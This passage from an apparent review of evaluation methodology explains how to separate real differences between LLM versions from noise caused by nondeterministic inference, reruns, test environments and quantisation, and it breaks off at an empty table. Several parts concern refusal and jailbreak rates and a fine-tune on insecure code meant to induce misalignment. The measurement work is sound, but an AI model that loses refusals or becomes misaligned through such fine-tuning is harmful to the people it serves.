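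Token probabilities are the most sensitive measure. Yuan and colleagues could use them to tell which settings caused more noise, while accuracy showed no clear pattern. However, the noise floor has to be in the same units as the final claim. If scores have a standard deviation of *s* across configurations, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of √2 × *s*, and about 95% of such differences fall within 2.8 × *s*. Two versions would therefore have to differ by about 4 points to stand out at the median spread of 1.5 points, and by about 25 points, or seven to eight problems out of 30, for the most variable model on AIME. Averaging many sampled answers to each problem greatly reduces the spread. With 64 answers per problem, that model's spread fell to 0.4 points across six configurations.

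An evaluator testing a claim about refusals should measure harmless variation in refusals, using the same scorer as the real comparison. *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026) changed only how requests to three small models were batched, and the automatic safety label changed in 0.51% of cases. A reviewer read 63 of the changed cases and found that the model's behaviour had changed in only 17, which implies a true rate of about 0.16%. Most of the others were scoring errors, such as a reworded refusal that the scorer misread. The lower rate describes the models better, but an evaluator who relies on the automatic scorer should use the higher rate as the floor, because the same errors will affect the comparison between versions.

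A follow-up on 15 models found rates from 0% to 2.39%. Models whose wording changed more often also tended to have more changes in their safety labels (a correlation of 0.91), so counting changed outputs is a simple way to find which models need a closer look.

### Removing the noise instead

SGLang's deterministic mode and a similar one in vLLM, another widely used engine, rely on batch-invariant kernels, which can be slow. Gond and colleagues measured a loss of 24% to 36% of SGLang's throughput. When only one of 11 simultaneous requests required a repeatable answer, the whole batch slowed from 931 tokens per second to 415. Their system, LLM-42, generates tokens with the ordinary fast kernels and then recomputes them in blocks of a fixed size, so that the order of addition is always the same. If a recomputed token differs from the original, the system discards the original and every token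 after it, then continues from the recomputed one. LLM-42 reached 911 tokens per second in the same test.

*MarginGate* (2026) describes a more selective version, which rechecks only the steps where the top tokens are nearly tied, 15% to 19% of steps in two models. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) keeps the fast kernels but stops the engine from switching between them when the batch changes. It reports a delay per token of 1.04 to 1.17 times normal, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the engines' own deterministic modes. Speed is therefore no longer a strong reason for evaluators to avoid deterministic runs.

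Getting matching results from different types of GPU is harder. Yuan and colleagues' remedy, LayerCast, stores the weights in 16 bits but calculates in 32. When Cooper and colleagues tested it on three types of GPU, at most 0.51% of problems diverged, compared with 31% to 100% in ordinary BF16. Their own system, ReproFuse, also fixes the order of addition in the large matrix multiplications. It eliminated divergence in 11 of 12 combinations of model and benchmark. In the twelfth, one problem still diverged because ReproFuse leaves the attention calculation to the standard kernels, but the final answer to that problem was the same.

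A deterministic mode can work on one model and fail on another. Qin and colleagues compared logits bit by bit and found that vLLM's mode passed every test on Llama 3.1 8B. On Google's Gemma 3 4B, the deterministic modes of both vLLM and SGLang failed some comparisons under every condition tested. Some differences in logits don't change the text, but an evaluator who needs exact repeatability should test the mode on their own model.

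### When the weights change

Deterministic kernels, like a fixed seed, make a model's outputs repeatable only while its weights stay the same. Any change to the weights shifts the logits slightly and reverses some near-ties between tokens.

*Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026) compares two ways of running models fine-tuned with adapters, which are small sets of extra weights. The software can apply an adapter separately or merge it into the main weights. The two forms are algebraically the same model, but merging rounds the result to BF16. Depending on the training method, the two forms agreed on 92.4% to 99.1% of 3,406 test answers, and most of the measured rates of behaviour barely changed. A test for identical output would have reported a change nearly every time. But rounding did weaken the effect of one training method, probably because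 that method made many tiny changes to the weights and rounding erased some of them. The researchers could detect this from the rates of behaviour, but not from the number of changed answers.

Further training can magnify a small difference. In *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training* (2026), the researchers changed a model's weights by about one part in 100,000, then trained the original and the altered copy for another 200 steps. The two models gave different answers to 16.2% of benchmark questions, although their average error in predicting text was almost the same. The researchers chose a particularly sensitive point in training, so this figure is not typical.

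A deterministic engine gives a noise floor of zero, so almost any change to the weights will exceed it. In FP32, the most variable reasoning model scored the same on AIME in every run, but only because every near-tie between tokens was resolved the same way. A trivial change to the weights could resolve several of them differently and move the score by a few problems. To judge a fine-tune, the evaluator still needs to measure how much the score moves when near-ties are resolved differently, either by varying the batch size in 16-bit arithmetic or by sampling several answers to each question.

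Exact comparison is most useful when the weights have not changed and the output should be identical, for example after an engineer rewrites the code that schedules requests. If the engine is deterministic, a single mismatch proves that the new code altered the calculation, and a complete match proves that behaviour on the tested prompts has not changed.

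## Measuring variation from reruns, seeds and the test environment

Scores also vary from run to run because of random token sampling and, for agents, the test environment. An evaluator can measure both effects by running one model on the same test several times. Reruns take a lot of compute, though, and reduce only part of the uncertainty in a score.

### Prediction noise and data noise

Wang gives formulas for the two kinds of noise introduced in the opening section, prediction noise (different answers to one item) and data noise (a different choice of items). Suppose the model has a chance *pᵢ* of getting item *i* right, and *p̄* is the average of these chances over *N* items. For items marked right or wrong,

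*p̄*(1 − *p̄*) = average of (*pᵢ* − *p̄*)² + average of *pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*).

The left side is the total variance of a single answer's score. The first term on the right is the data variance, and the second is the prediction variance. Dividing any of the three by *N* and taking the square root gives the matching standard error.

If a model always solves 40 items on a 100-item test, never solves 30 and has an even chance on each of the other 30, its average score is 55% and the total variance is 0.55 × 0.45 = 0.2475. The prediction variance is 0.25 for each of the 30 uncertain items and zero for the rest, which averages to 0.075 over the whole test. The remaining 0.1725 is data variance.

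| Standard error of the score | 1 run | 10 runs | Endless runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction noise | 2.7 points | 0.9 | 0 |
| Data noise | 4.2 points | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| Total | 5.0 points | 4.2 | 4.2 |

Ten runs take ten times as much compute as one and hardly improve a claim about the wider population of items. They help far more when an evaluator compares the model with itself on the same items. Data noise drops out of that comparison because both runs contain the same easy and hard items, so a noise floor measured from reruns consists entirely of prediction noise. The difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of √2 × 2.7 = 3.9 points, and the difference between two ten-run averages has one of 1.2 points.

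When two versions of a model are closely related, data noise can be much smaller than prediction noise. Wang compared two training runs that started from the same checkpoint, using SWE-bench Verified, 500 tasks in which an agent must fix a reported fault in real software. Data noise in the difference between the runs was only about a sixth of the prediction noise. With one answer per task, the better run led by 1.7 standard errors. Averaging the results of five consecutive checkpoints increased its lead to 3.5 standard errors.

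Nobody knows the true chances *pᵢ*, so the evaluator has to estimate the two variances from *K* answers to each item. Putting the observed share of right answers straight into the formula goes wrong when *K* is small, because luck makes the items look more different from one another than they are. Wang's correction has two steps:

- for the prediction variance, average *s*(1 − *s*) over the items, where *s* is an item's observed share of right answers, and multiply by *K*/(*K* − 1);
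- for the data variance, take the variance of the observed shares and subtract the prediction variance divided by *K*.

Wang tried the formulas on two models with five answers per question. Even with 2,000 questions, the uncorrected estimate of the data variance in the difference between the models was about 70% off. Adding more questions doesn't remove the error, because each one adds the same bias.

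With two runs, the prediction variance is half the share of items that flipped. The standard deviation of the difference between the runs is the square root of the number of flips, divided by the number of items. In the example, about 15 of the 100 items would flip, which again gives √15/100, or 3.9 points.

### Tests with thirty questions

Prediction noise is largest on small tests, and many researchers have measured progress in reasoning on very small ones. AIME'24 has 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points, and AMC'23, a similar test, has 40, so each is worth 2.5. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran nine reasoning models 20 times each, changing only the sampling seed. Scores on AIME'24 varied by up to 15 points between seeds.

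They then re-evaluated published models with ten seeds each. A small DeepSeek model that many teams had used as a starting point averaged 28.7% on AIME'24, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points across seeds. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, most models' standard deviations were below 2 points.

Some published improvements disappeared on retesting. Open-RS1 is a further-trained version of that DeepSeek model, and its developers had reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several mathematics tests. Over ten seeds it scored 28.9% on AIME'24, practically the same as the original. DeepScaleR, another version, scored 37.0%, which is 8.3 points above the original, a lead of about three standard errors.

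Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten seeds for tests of this size. With a standard deviation of 4.8 points, the average of ten seeds has a standard error of 1.5, so two such averages still have to differ by about 4 points to be distinguishable from seed variation. Running more seeds on the same problems also can't show whether a gain would hold on different ones. Several models that had improved on the 2024 problems gained much less on those from 2025, which the researchers attribute to overfitting.

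### Why agents vary from run to run

In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured how much coding agents vary between runs. They tested each of three models with two scaffolds (the software that gives a model its tools and returns the results) at two temperatures, one of them 0. Each of the 12 configurations attempted all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified ten times, producing 60,000 trajectories (complete records of an agent's work on a task).

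Within each configuration, the best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. The standard deviations ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5. Temperature 0 did not reduce the standard deviation in any of the six pairs of model and scaffold, and in four of them it was 1.5 points or more. With one scaffold, temperature 0 also lowered the share of tasks that the model DeepSWE-preview solved, from 31.4% at its recommended temperature to 20.4%.

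The runs usually diverge within the first 1% of the trajectory. DeepSWE-preview's runs typically diverged at the 5th token at its normal temperature and at the 56th at temperature 0. In the latter case, the causes are the rounding effects described in the previous section and any differences in the environment. In one task from Django, a toolkit for building websites, two runs at temperature 0 had the same first 93 tokens. One then searched a single file and inserted its correction in the wrong place, which broke the program. The other searched the whole directory, found the right place and solved the task.

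Long tasks have more points at which runs can diverge. *SaaS-Bench* (2026) tests agents on business software and allows partial credit. On one task, the same model scored between 0 and 0.679 on different runs, although the software started from an identical state each time. Scores varied most on complex tasks that involved several applications.

An evaluator can roughly predict this spread before doing any reruns. Wang found that on many benchmarks the models' chances of success on individual items follow a common pattern (a beta distribution), with most items either nearly always solved or nearly always failed. For an average score *p* on *N* items, the standard deviation between runs is then about √(*p*(1 − *p*)/(2*N*)). For DeepSWE-preview with the second scaffold, which solved 34.4% of 500 tasks, this gives 1.5 points, the same as Bjarnason and colleagues measured. For the DeepSeek model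 on AIME'24, it gives 5.8 points against a measured 4.8. The formula underestimates the spread on multiple-choice tests where a model is close to guessing.

### The test environment

Reruns on one system can't reveal an effect that the system has on every run. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran the same models on five computing clusters, and one model's average on AIME'24 differed by up to 8 points between them. Some of that difference is chance, because with ten seeds per cluster, the highest and lowest of five averages would typically differ by about 4 points even if the clusters had no effect. The environment matters more for agents, because they install software and run programs on the test machine.

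In February 2026, Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* described an experiment on Terminal-Bench 2.0. Each task runs in a container, an isolated environment with a guaranteed amount of memory and processor time and a limit on how much it may use. Anthropic's system had set both the guarantee and the limit to the amount the benchmark specifies for the task, so a brief rise in memory use was enough to make it kill the container, even if the agent was about to succeed. As many as 6% of tasks failed because of such infrastructure errors, most of which were unrelated to the model's ability.

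Anthropic then ran one Claude model under six resource settings, from strict enforcement to no ceiling at all, and kept the tasks and scaffold the same. Success was 6 points higher without a ceiling than under strict enforcement (p < 0.01). The gain came from two different causes, which took over from each other at about three times the specified resources:

- Up to that point, infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% to 2.1% of tasks, but the success rate did not change significantly (p = 0.40). Most of the agents that had crashed were not on the way to a correct solution.
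- Beyond it, errors fell by only another 1.6 points while success rose by almost 4. The agents were now solving tasks by methods that need a lot of memory, such as installing large packages or running heavy test suites.

Generous resources make the test easier, and they help some models more than others. On a task about fitting a statistical model, some models began by installing the standard Python data science packages and exceeded the memory limit before writing any of the solution. Others wrote the mathematics themselves and stayed within the limit. A fine-tune that changes only which approach the model tries first could therefore appear to make it more or less capable, depending on the memory limit, even when both versions run on identical machines.

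Anthropic recommends setting a guaranteed amount and a separate ceiling, chosen so that scores at the two differ by no more than noise. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a ceiling of three times the specification met this condition. The right multiple depends on the benchmark. On 227 SWE-bench problems with ten attempts each, five times the memory raised the score by only 1.54 points. Anthropic's staff have also seen pass rates vary with the time of day, probably because the model service responds more slowly when it is busy, but they have not measured this.

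Terminal-Bench's developers used the method for version 4.0. They ran the tasks with a large surplus of resources and then chose a setting that did not affect the scores. Every task now has an eight-hour limit, which the leading models rarely or never reach. The remaining errors are mostly refusals and answers that exceed the output token limit, so they come from the model and its settings. Sonnet 5 was a partial exception because it sometimes ran out of time. It used 21.6 billion tokens in its run, compared with 6.5 billion for Opus 5.

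The benchmark's version numbers now show whether old results are still usable. A change in the first number means the tasks or the agents' environment changed and everyone must rerun their models. A change in the second means only the grading changed, so saved work can be graded again. Old scores remain valid after a change in the third. The same rule suits private tests. For example, if the memory limit has changed since the reference model's last run, the evaluator has to run the reference model again along with the new version.

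### How far apart two runs must be

The previous section's rule of thumb, that two single runs must differ by about 2.8 standard deviations to stand out, also applies to reruns. The threshold is 1.96 × √2 × σ, where σ is the standard deviation of a model's score from run to run and the √2 arises because the variances of two independent runs add. Bjarnason and colleagues found a median σ of 1.5 points, which gives a threshold of 4.2 points, so a reported improvement of 2 or 3 points from one run each could easily be noise. Averaging *m* runs of each version divides the threshold by √*m*. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, at this noise level, an evaluator needs nine runs of each agent to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 2 points, and 36 runs of each for a difference of 1 point.

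The rule requires the true σ, but evaluators usually estimate it from a handful of runs. If three runs give a standard deviation *s*, the 95% confidence interval for σ runs from about half of *s* to six times *s*. An evaluator who substitutes *s* for σ in the rule will declare an unchanged model different 19% of the time instead of 5%. To bring the rate back to 5%, the evaluator has to replace the factor of 1.96 with 4.30, the *t*-distribution value for three runs, which raises the threshold to 6.1*s*.

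*SWE-agent* (2024), an early coding agent, shows how totals from a few runs can mislead. Six runs on the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Lite each solved between 17.3% and 18.7% of the tasks, with a standard deviation of 0.49 points. The researchers concluded that the average varied relatively little, but noted that results on single tasks changed considerably. The agent solved an average of 17.9% of tasks in one attempt and 23.9% in at least one of two attempts, so about 12% of tasks, or 36, were solved in only one of two typical runs. By the square-root rule, the standard deviation between runs should then have been about 1.4 points, nearly three times the reported figure, so the six totals were probably close together by luck.

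Item-level results therefore give a much better estimate of σ than totals do. Wang simulated five runs of a 100-item test in which each item was a coin flip. The variance estimated from the five totals was typically off by about 70%, and the variance estimated from the answers to each item by about 3%. But the item-level method assumes that luck on one item is independent of luck on the others, so it doesn't account for problems like an overloaded server, which can spoil many items in one run. Both estimates are worth computing, because if the totals vary much more than the item-level estimate implies, something is affecting whole runs.

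Pooling is another remedy. *DecoyCount* has three repeats for each of six models under three kinds of prompt, for a total of 18 estimates of σ. None is reliable alone, but together they provide as much information about a common σ as 37 runs of one model would, and they give the 1.93-point floor from the opening section. Pooling hides differences, though. The floor was 2.22 points for a plain counting question and 1.57 points for one with a hint about how to count.

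The differences between models are harder to estimate. The text of *DecoyCount* gives the thirteenfold range mentioned in the opening section, but the standard deviations in its results table span a roughly thirtyfold range, from 0.04 points for GPT-6-astra on multi-step questions to 1.26 for Kimi-k3 on plain ones. Chance probably accounts for much of both extremes. At Kimi-k3's accuracy of 17%, independent answers to 1,586 items can't produce a true standard deviation above 0.95. Pooled over the three kinds of prompt, the standard deviation is 1.09 points for Kimi-k3 and 0.42 for GPT-6-astra, so Kimi-k3 seems noisier by a factor closer to three than to thirty.

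In *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured run-to-run variation for four coding agents on two sets of tasks, with three runs each. The standard deviation of the success rate ranged from 0.87 points, for Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code on 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, to 4.00 points, for MiniMax-M3 in a simpler scaffold on 100 tasks from the harder SWE-bench Pro. The scaffold may also affect the variation, since Sonnet 4.6 had a lower standard deviation in Claude Code than in the simpler scaffold on both sets (0.87 against 1.32, and 2.08 against 3.00), but three runs each is weak evidence.

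To save money, Hu and colleagues ran most of their modified agents only once and compared each with the average of three runs of the unmodified agent. They counted a change as robust if it exceeded 1.90*s*, where *s* is the standard deviation of those three runs. The factor 1.90 is the one-sided 5% threshold of 1.645 multiplied by √(1 + 1/3) = 1.15, which accounts for the noise in both the single run and the three-run average. Because *s* is estimated from only three runs, the true risk of a false alarm in a given direction is closer to 12% than to 5%. The method also assumes that the modified agents are as noisy as the original. To check this, they repeated nine of the modified cases and found one in which the cost of a task varied 2.4 times as much as it did for the unmodified agent.

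A floor for the success rate does not apply to other measures. Hu and colleagues also counted wasteful habits, such as rerunning a test when nothing had changed. Costs varied by 2% to 8% from run to run, while the frequency of a habit typically varied by 16% of its average, and by 44% in the worst case. They therefore did not judge whether a change in any single habit was robust.

### Splitting one agent's runs in half

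When an evaluator has several runs of each agent and many measures of behaviour, the variation between an agent's own runs can provide the floor for harmless variation. *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (Badertdinov and Golubev, 2026) examines whether agents with nearly equal success rates work in different ways. It compares 60 pairs of agents that used the same scaffold and had success rates within one point of each other. The six measures include the number of actions, the share of actions spent exploring the code and the number of tests run. A measure counted as different if the 95% interval for the difference between the two agents excluded zero.

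For the null comparison, four of an agent's five runs on each task were divided at random into two halves, which were compared as if they came from different agents. This was repeated 100 times for each agent.

| Measures that differ | Two halves of one agent's runs | Two agents with equal success rates |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 of 6 | 30.5% | 100% |
| At least 2 of 6 | 6.4% | 100% |
| At least 3 of 6 | 0.8% | 96.7% |

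An agent differed from itself on at least one measure in nearly a third of the splits. Each measure that the researchers report individually gave a false alarm about 6% of the time, close to the intended 5%. At that rate, six independent measures would produce at least one false alarm about 31% of the time. An evaluator who reports whichever of six behaviours has changed will therefore often report noise. A difference on three or more measures is strong evidence that two agents work differently, since it almost never arose within one agent.

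The method needs no extra runs and no formula for the noise, so it suits measures whose statistical behaviour nobody has worked out. Each half contains only two runs per task, so the raw differences between halves are about 1.6 times as large as those between two full sets of five. Badertdinov and Golubev avoid this problem by computing a new interval for every comparison, but someone who uses the raw spread as a floor has to scale it down. Like any floor, this one leaves out variation in conditions that all the runs shared, such as the computing cluster.

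## Using quantised copies as a yardstick

Rerunning a model doesn't change its weights, so it can't show how much an ordinary, accepted change to the weights affects the answers. Quantised copies can, and they take little compute to make because they need no further training. Developers quantise almost every model that reaches a broad audience, according to *The Model You Audit Is Not the Model You Ship* (Ferrara, 2026). If people already accept 8-bit copies, a fine-tune that changes a model "no more than moving to 8 bits" sounds safe.

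People accept quantised copies mainly because they save memory and still do well on benchmarks. Ferrara points out that developers usually rely on the full-precision model's safety evaluation and rarely repeat it for the compressed copy. Wide use is therefore weak evidence that a copy behaves like the original.

### What rounding does to weights and outputs

The simplest method, round-to-nearest, splits the weights into groups, often of 128. With *b* bits, it can store 2^*b* different values per group, which it spaces evenly between the group's smallest and largest weights. It then rounds each weight to the nearest value. The step between values is (max − min)/(2^*b* − 1), in the notation of *Give Me BF16 or Give Me Death?* (Kurtić, Marques and colleagues, 2025). If a group runs from −0.8 to 1.2, the step is 0.133 at 4 bits and 0.0078 at 8 bits, so a weight of 0.5 becomes 0.533 at 4 bits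 and 0.502 at 8.

More elaborate methods reduce the damage. GPTQ, for example, uses sample text to adjust the weights so that their errors partly cancel out. Some methods also round the activations, the intermediate values the model computes for each request. This is harder because a few activations can be 100 times larger than the average, so the steps have to cover a wider range.

Where the steps are placed also matters. Some software centres them on zero, so in the example they would run from −1.2 to 1.2, and those below −0.8 would go unused. The range would be 1.2 times as wide as necessary, which Helcig and colleagues prove increases the variance of the rounding error by 44% (1.2² = 1.44). On Llama 3.1 8B, steps fitted to the actual range met their stricter standard at 5.5 bits per weight, while centred steps needed 7.

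These errors shift the logits and reverse near-ties between tokens, as rounding in the arithmetic does. But unlike the effects of server load, they are the same on every run, so averaging over repeated runs of one copy doesn't remove them.

### Level accuracy and changed answers

Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) showed in *Accuracy is Not All You Need* that a stable average can conceal changes in individual answers. They tested six quantisation methods on seven benchmarks. Accuracy changed by 0% to 2%, but up to 13.6% of answers flipped. The exception was GPTQ with 8-bit weights and 16-bit activations, which caused almost no flips.

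Other 8-bit methods did much worse. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, one method that rounds both weights and activations to 8 bits changed 1.6% of the answers that the model Yi-34B had got right, and another changed 36.4%. A limit of "no larger than moving to 8 bits" could therefore allow almost no change or a very large one, so an evaluator has to name the method as well as the number of bits.

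Gains and losses nearly cancel, even though a random change should spoil more right answers than it repairs. Dutta and colleagues explain this by the gap in probability between the model's first and second choices, which is usually wider when the model is right, making its right answers harder to change. A 4-bit copy of Llama 2 70B changed 5.0% of the right answers on MMLU and 13.2% of the wrong ones. If the original had 60 right out of 100, the copy would lose 3 of them. It would also change about 5 of the 40 wrong answers, and nearly 2 of those would become right by chance, since each question has three other options. About five answers would flip between right and wrong, but the score would fall by only about one point.

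Dutta and colleagues also argued that flips indicate worse quality. GPT-4 graded the copies' replies in 80 short conversations, and copies with more flips got lower grades. The researchers proposed the number of flips and the KL divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, as ways to judge a copy without much computation. The two measures ranked copies almost identically on MMLU (a correlation of 0.98).

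Later work confirms the flips but disputes the link to quality. *Displacement Is Not Direction* (Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues, 2026) compared 28 quantised copies of one Qwen model and 41 of Devstral, a coding model. Across all the copies, a larger KL divergence went with lower benchmark scores (correlations of −0.72 for Qwen and −0.86 for Devstral). Among the copies closest to the original, which people would normally choose, the correlations were 0.00 and −0.24. With only 16 or 17 such copies of each model, the study could not detect a correlation weaker than about 0.5, so a modest link remains possible.

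Their explanation is an identity. If *V* of *N* answers flip and a fraction *f* of the flips are improvements, the score changes by *V*(2*f* − 1)/*N*. With 100 flips in 1,000 answers, the score stays the same if half are improvements and falls by 2 points if 40% are. KL divergence tracked *V* fairly well but *f* only weakly.

*How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) gives a more extreme case. Two copies of Gemma 3 4B, made by deleting weights in different ways, had the same KL divergence from the original and changed nearly the same share of tokens, but one lost 33.3 points of accuracy and the other gained 4.8.

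The claim about conversations has also weakened. Kurtić and colleagues gave 500 difficult prompts to Llama 3.1 models of three sizes and to their carefully tuned 8-bit and 4-bit copies. A judge compared the replies, and the 95% intervals all overlapped. A large general decline therefore looks unlikely when the quantisation is done well, though overlapping intervals don't prove equal quality.

### Task-lossless and distribution-lossless copies

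Helcig and colleagues set two standards. The task standard is based only on scores. The distribution standard uses the expected acceptance rate, which is Σ min(*p*, *q*) averaged over a text, where *p* and *q* are the probabilities that the original and the copy give each possible next token. The name comes from speculative decoding, where this is the share of the copy's proposals that the original would accept.

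Suppose the original gives three tokens probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and a copy gives them 65%, 30% and 5%. The acceptance rate is the sum of the smaller probability for each token, 60 + 30 + 5 = 95%. The total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences, (5 + 0 + 5)/2 = 5%. The acceptance rate and this distance always add up to 100%.

The KL divergence, Σ *p* ln(*p*/*q*), is 0.021 here. A second copy with probabilities of 65%, 27% and 8% has the same acceptance rate of 95%, but a KL divergence of only 0.006. The first copy's figure is higher because it halved the probability of the rarest token, and KL divergence gives such a drop heavy weight. The total variation distance is at most √(KL/2), by a standard inequality, which gives upper limits of 10.3% and 5.4% for the two copies. The true distance is 5% for both, so a KL figure alone may be a poor guide to how much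 the probabilities overlap.

An acceptance rate of 99% means the two models would pick the same token 99% of the time if their random draws were matched as closely as possible. Independent draws agree far less often, and in the example even two draws from the original model agree only 46% of the time (0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1²). Small differences accumulate over a long answer, so a distribution-lossless copy can easily fail a test that requires identical text.

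Helcig and colleagues look for the smallest copy that meets a standard by giving each group of layers its own bit width, from 2 to 8. They measure how much quantising each group to each width degrades the output, then search for the smallest combination that should meet the standard. For the task standard, they assume that the loss of accuracy is proportional to the KL divergence. For example, if a 4-bit copy has a divergence of 0.03 and keeps 97% of the original's accuracy, a copy would need a divergence below 0.01 to keep 99%.

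That assumption seems to conflict with the results of Nikolić and colleagues, who found no correlation. The most likely explanation is that, for copies close to the original, the predicted differences in accuracy are about one per cent, which benchmark noise and differences between quantisation methods can easily hide.

The table shows average results over seven benchmark scores and three seeds.

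| Model | Task-lossless copy, bits per weight | Accuracy kept | Distribution-lossless copy, bits per weight | Accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 4.72 | 100.3% | 5.70 | 99.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 3.59 | 99.6% | 4.98 | 100.3% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 3.30 | 99.1% | 5.19 | 99.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.59 | 99.1% | 6.55 | 99.9% |

The lowest figure, 3.30 bits, leaves out layers that stayed at 16 bits. For some models the researchers also relaxed the distribution standard from 99% to 98.5%.

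In practice, "task-lossless" meant keeping at least 99% of the average accuracy, which allows larger losses on single benchmarks. The task-lossless copy of Llama 3.3 70B scored 68.3% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, compared with 70.8% for the original. A plain 4-bit copy of Qwen3-8B narrowly missed the standard, keeping 97.6% of the average accuracy, but lost 11 points on one form of MMLU.

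Behaviour can also change while the score stays the same. On 1,319 school mathematics problems, the task-lossless copy of Qwen3-8B generated 2.2% more reasoning tokens than the original (p < 0.00001). The distribution-lossless copy generated no more than the original.

Felicio connects the acceptance rate to greedy decoding. Across 802 compressed or deliberately disturbed copies of 19 models, the share of positions where the most probable token changed was typically 1.05 times the total variation distance, and between 0.89 and 1.29 times in 95% of cases. An acceptance rate of 99% therefore implies that roughly 1% of top tokens change. (Helcig and colleagues counted 1.9% for one such copy, on a small set of other texts.)

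KL divergence has no such fixed conversion, because the factor varied fourfold between models and texts. When Felicio compared copies across different models and texts, the copy with the smaller KL divergence changed more tokens in 10.8% of pairs. The copy with the smaller total variation did so in only 1.3%. Evaluators should therefore use total variation or the acceptance rate to compare a change with a published figure for an 8-bit copy.

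However, Felicio's conversion depends on compression disturbing the logits much as random noise would. Fine-tuning instead pushes them in chosen directions, and Felicio warns that for fine-tunes the relation "must be checked, not assumed".

### Changes in bias that averages hide

Hua, Lotfi and Chen (2026) ran the largest study of bias in quantised models, *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models*. They made five quantised copies of each of ten models and tested all of them on PostTrainingBiasBench, a collection of 13 bias datasets with about 85,000 questions. To test whether a bias score had changed by more than chance, they randomly swapped the original's and the copy's answers 1,000 times and checked how often swapping alone produced a difference as large as the one observed.

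After correction for the number of tests, 11.4% of the bias scores had changed significantly, about equally often for better and for worse. Many answers changed even where the score did not. On two datasets, 13% to 14% of answers flipped, and in a set of multi-turn conversations, 21% flipped between biased and unbiased.

The 8-bit copies changed about 2% of the bias scores significantly, while the four 4-bit methods changed 9% to 13%. Larger models were not consistently more stable. The original model's uncertainty was the best predictor of whether an answer would flip. Answers it was unsure about flipped 10% to 20% of the time, while confident answers rarely changed. The overall spread of uncertainty stayed almost the same after quantisation, so a check of average confidence would have missed these changes too.

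Effects on particular groups could be much larger in one model than the average across all models. Biased answers about short people fell by 1.1% across all models, but by 10.3% across the quantised copies of Qwen 2.5 14B. Biased answers about men rose by 1.6% across all models and by 7% across the Qwen copies.

Some of the flips are probably errors by the second model, which labelled the free-text answers. On some datasets only 40% to 55% of the changes it reported were real, so Hua and colleagues treat those flip rates as upper limits. The problem doesn't affect the nine multiple-choice datasets, where they compared the probabilities of fixed answers. All the questions were in English.

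Rababah, Qamar and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Equivalency*, reach a similar conclusion about accuracy. They quantised four models at 8 to 2 bits, tested them on three multiple-choice benchmarks and measured correctness agreement, the share of questions that both the original and the copy get right. The highest agreement was 68.2%, for a 6-bit copy of Mistral 7B on science questions, and they interpret this as a flip rate of 31.8%. That is too high, because the 31.8% includes questions that both versions got wrong. The original scored 80.8% and the copy 71.0%, so the true flip rate, the share of questions that only one version got right, is 80.8 + 71.0 − 2 × 68.2 = 15.4%.

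Even that figure may not measure the effect of quantisation. Vicuna 7B scored 59.4% on the same test at full precision, 69.9% at 8 bits and 69.3% at 4 bits. Rounding to 8 bits is very unlikely to add ten points when rounding further to 4 bits changes almost nothing. The full-precision models were probably tested with different software or prompts, in which case the flips have two causes. Running the original in the same program as its copies would separate them.

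### Which copies can serve as a reference

For claims about average ability, a well-made 8-bit copy is a reasonable harmless reference. In more than 500,000 evaluations of Llama 3.1 models, Kurtić and colleagues found practically no loss with an 8-bit floating-point format called FP8, and losses of 1% to 3% per task with 8-bit integers. A distribution-lossless copy at 5 to 6.6 bits is another good choice, with the advantage that its distance from the original has been measured. Four-bit copies often keep their average scores, but an evaluator shouldn't assume this, given the drop of 11 points on MMLU.

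The case is weaker for other behaviours:

- **Wording.** Even FP8 copies of the 70B and 405B models shared only about three-quarters of their words with the original's replies, so they suit a test of meaning better than a test of exact text.
- **Bias.** An 8-bit copy is a plausible candidate, but a 4-bit copy is not.
- **Following instructions and detecting hallucinations.** *Exploring the Trade-Offs* (2025), which covers models from 1 to 405 billion parameters, reports that quantised models often struggle with both, and that FP8 was the most robust format.
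- **Refusals.** Kaya's 4-bit copy, which complied with jailbreaks 10 points less often than its original, rules out any general assumption that 4-bit copies are harmless here.
- **Other languages.** Kurtić and colleagues name multilingual tasks as an open question.

Before using a quantised copy as a yardstick, the evaluator should test it on the behaviour being studied, with the same serving engine as in the real comparison. If the 8-bit copy refuses harmful requests 4 percentage points less often than the original, a rule that accepts any change no larger than the one caused by moving to 8 bits would permit a 4-point drop in refusals. Several copies made by different methods are better than one, because each method introduces its own fixed pattern of errors.

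The direction of the flips also matters. Suppose an 8-bit copy flips 8% of the answers on a refusal test, half towards refusing and half towards complying, so its refusal rate stays the same. A fine-tune that flips only 2%, all towards complying, changes fewer answers but makes the model less safe, because it lowers the refusal rate by 2 percentage points.

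## Using retrained and harmlessly fine-tuned models as controls

A quantised copy shows how rounding the weights affects behaviour. Fine-tuning instead changes the weights to make the example answers more probable, which can also shift behaviour unrelated to the examples. The matching rule therefore means comparing a fine-tune with another fine-tune, either a copy retrained with a new seed or one trained on harmless data.

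In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on insecure code and, separately, on secure code. Higher scores are better on every test in the table.

| Test | Original | Secure code | Insecure code | Loss against original | Loss against secure code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
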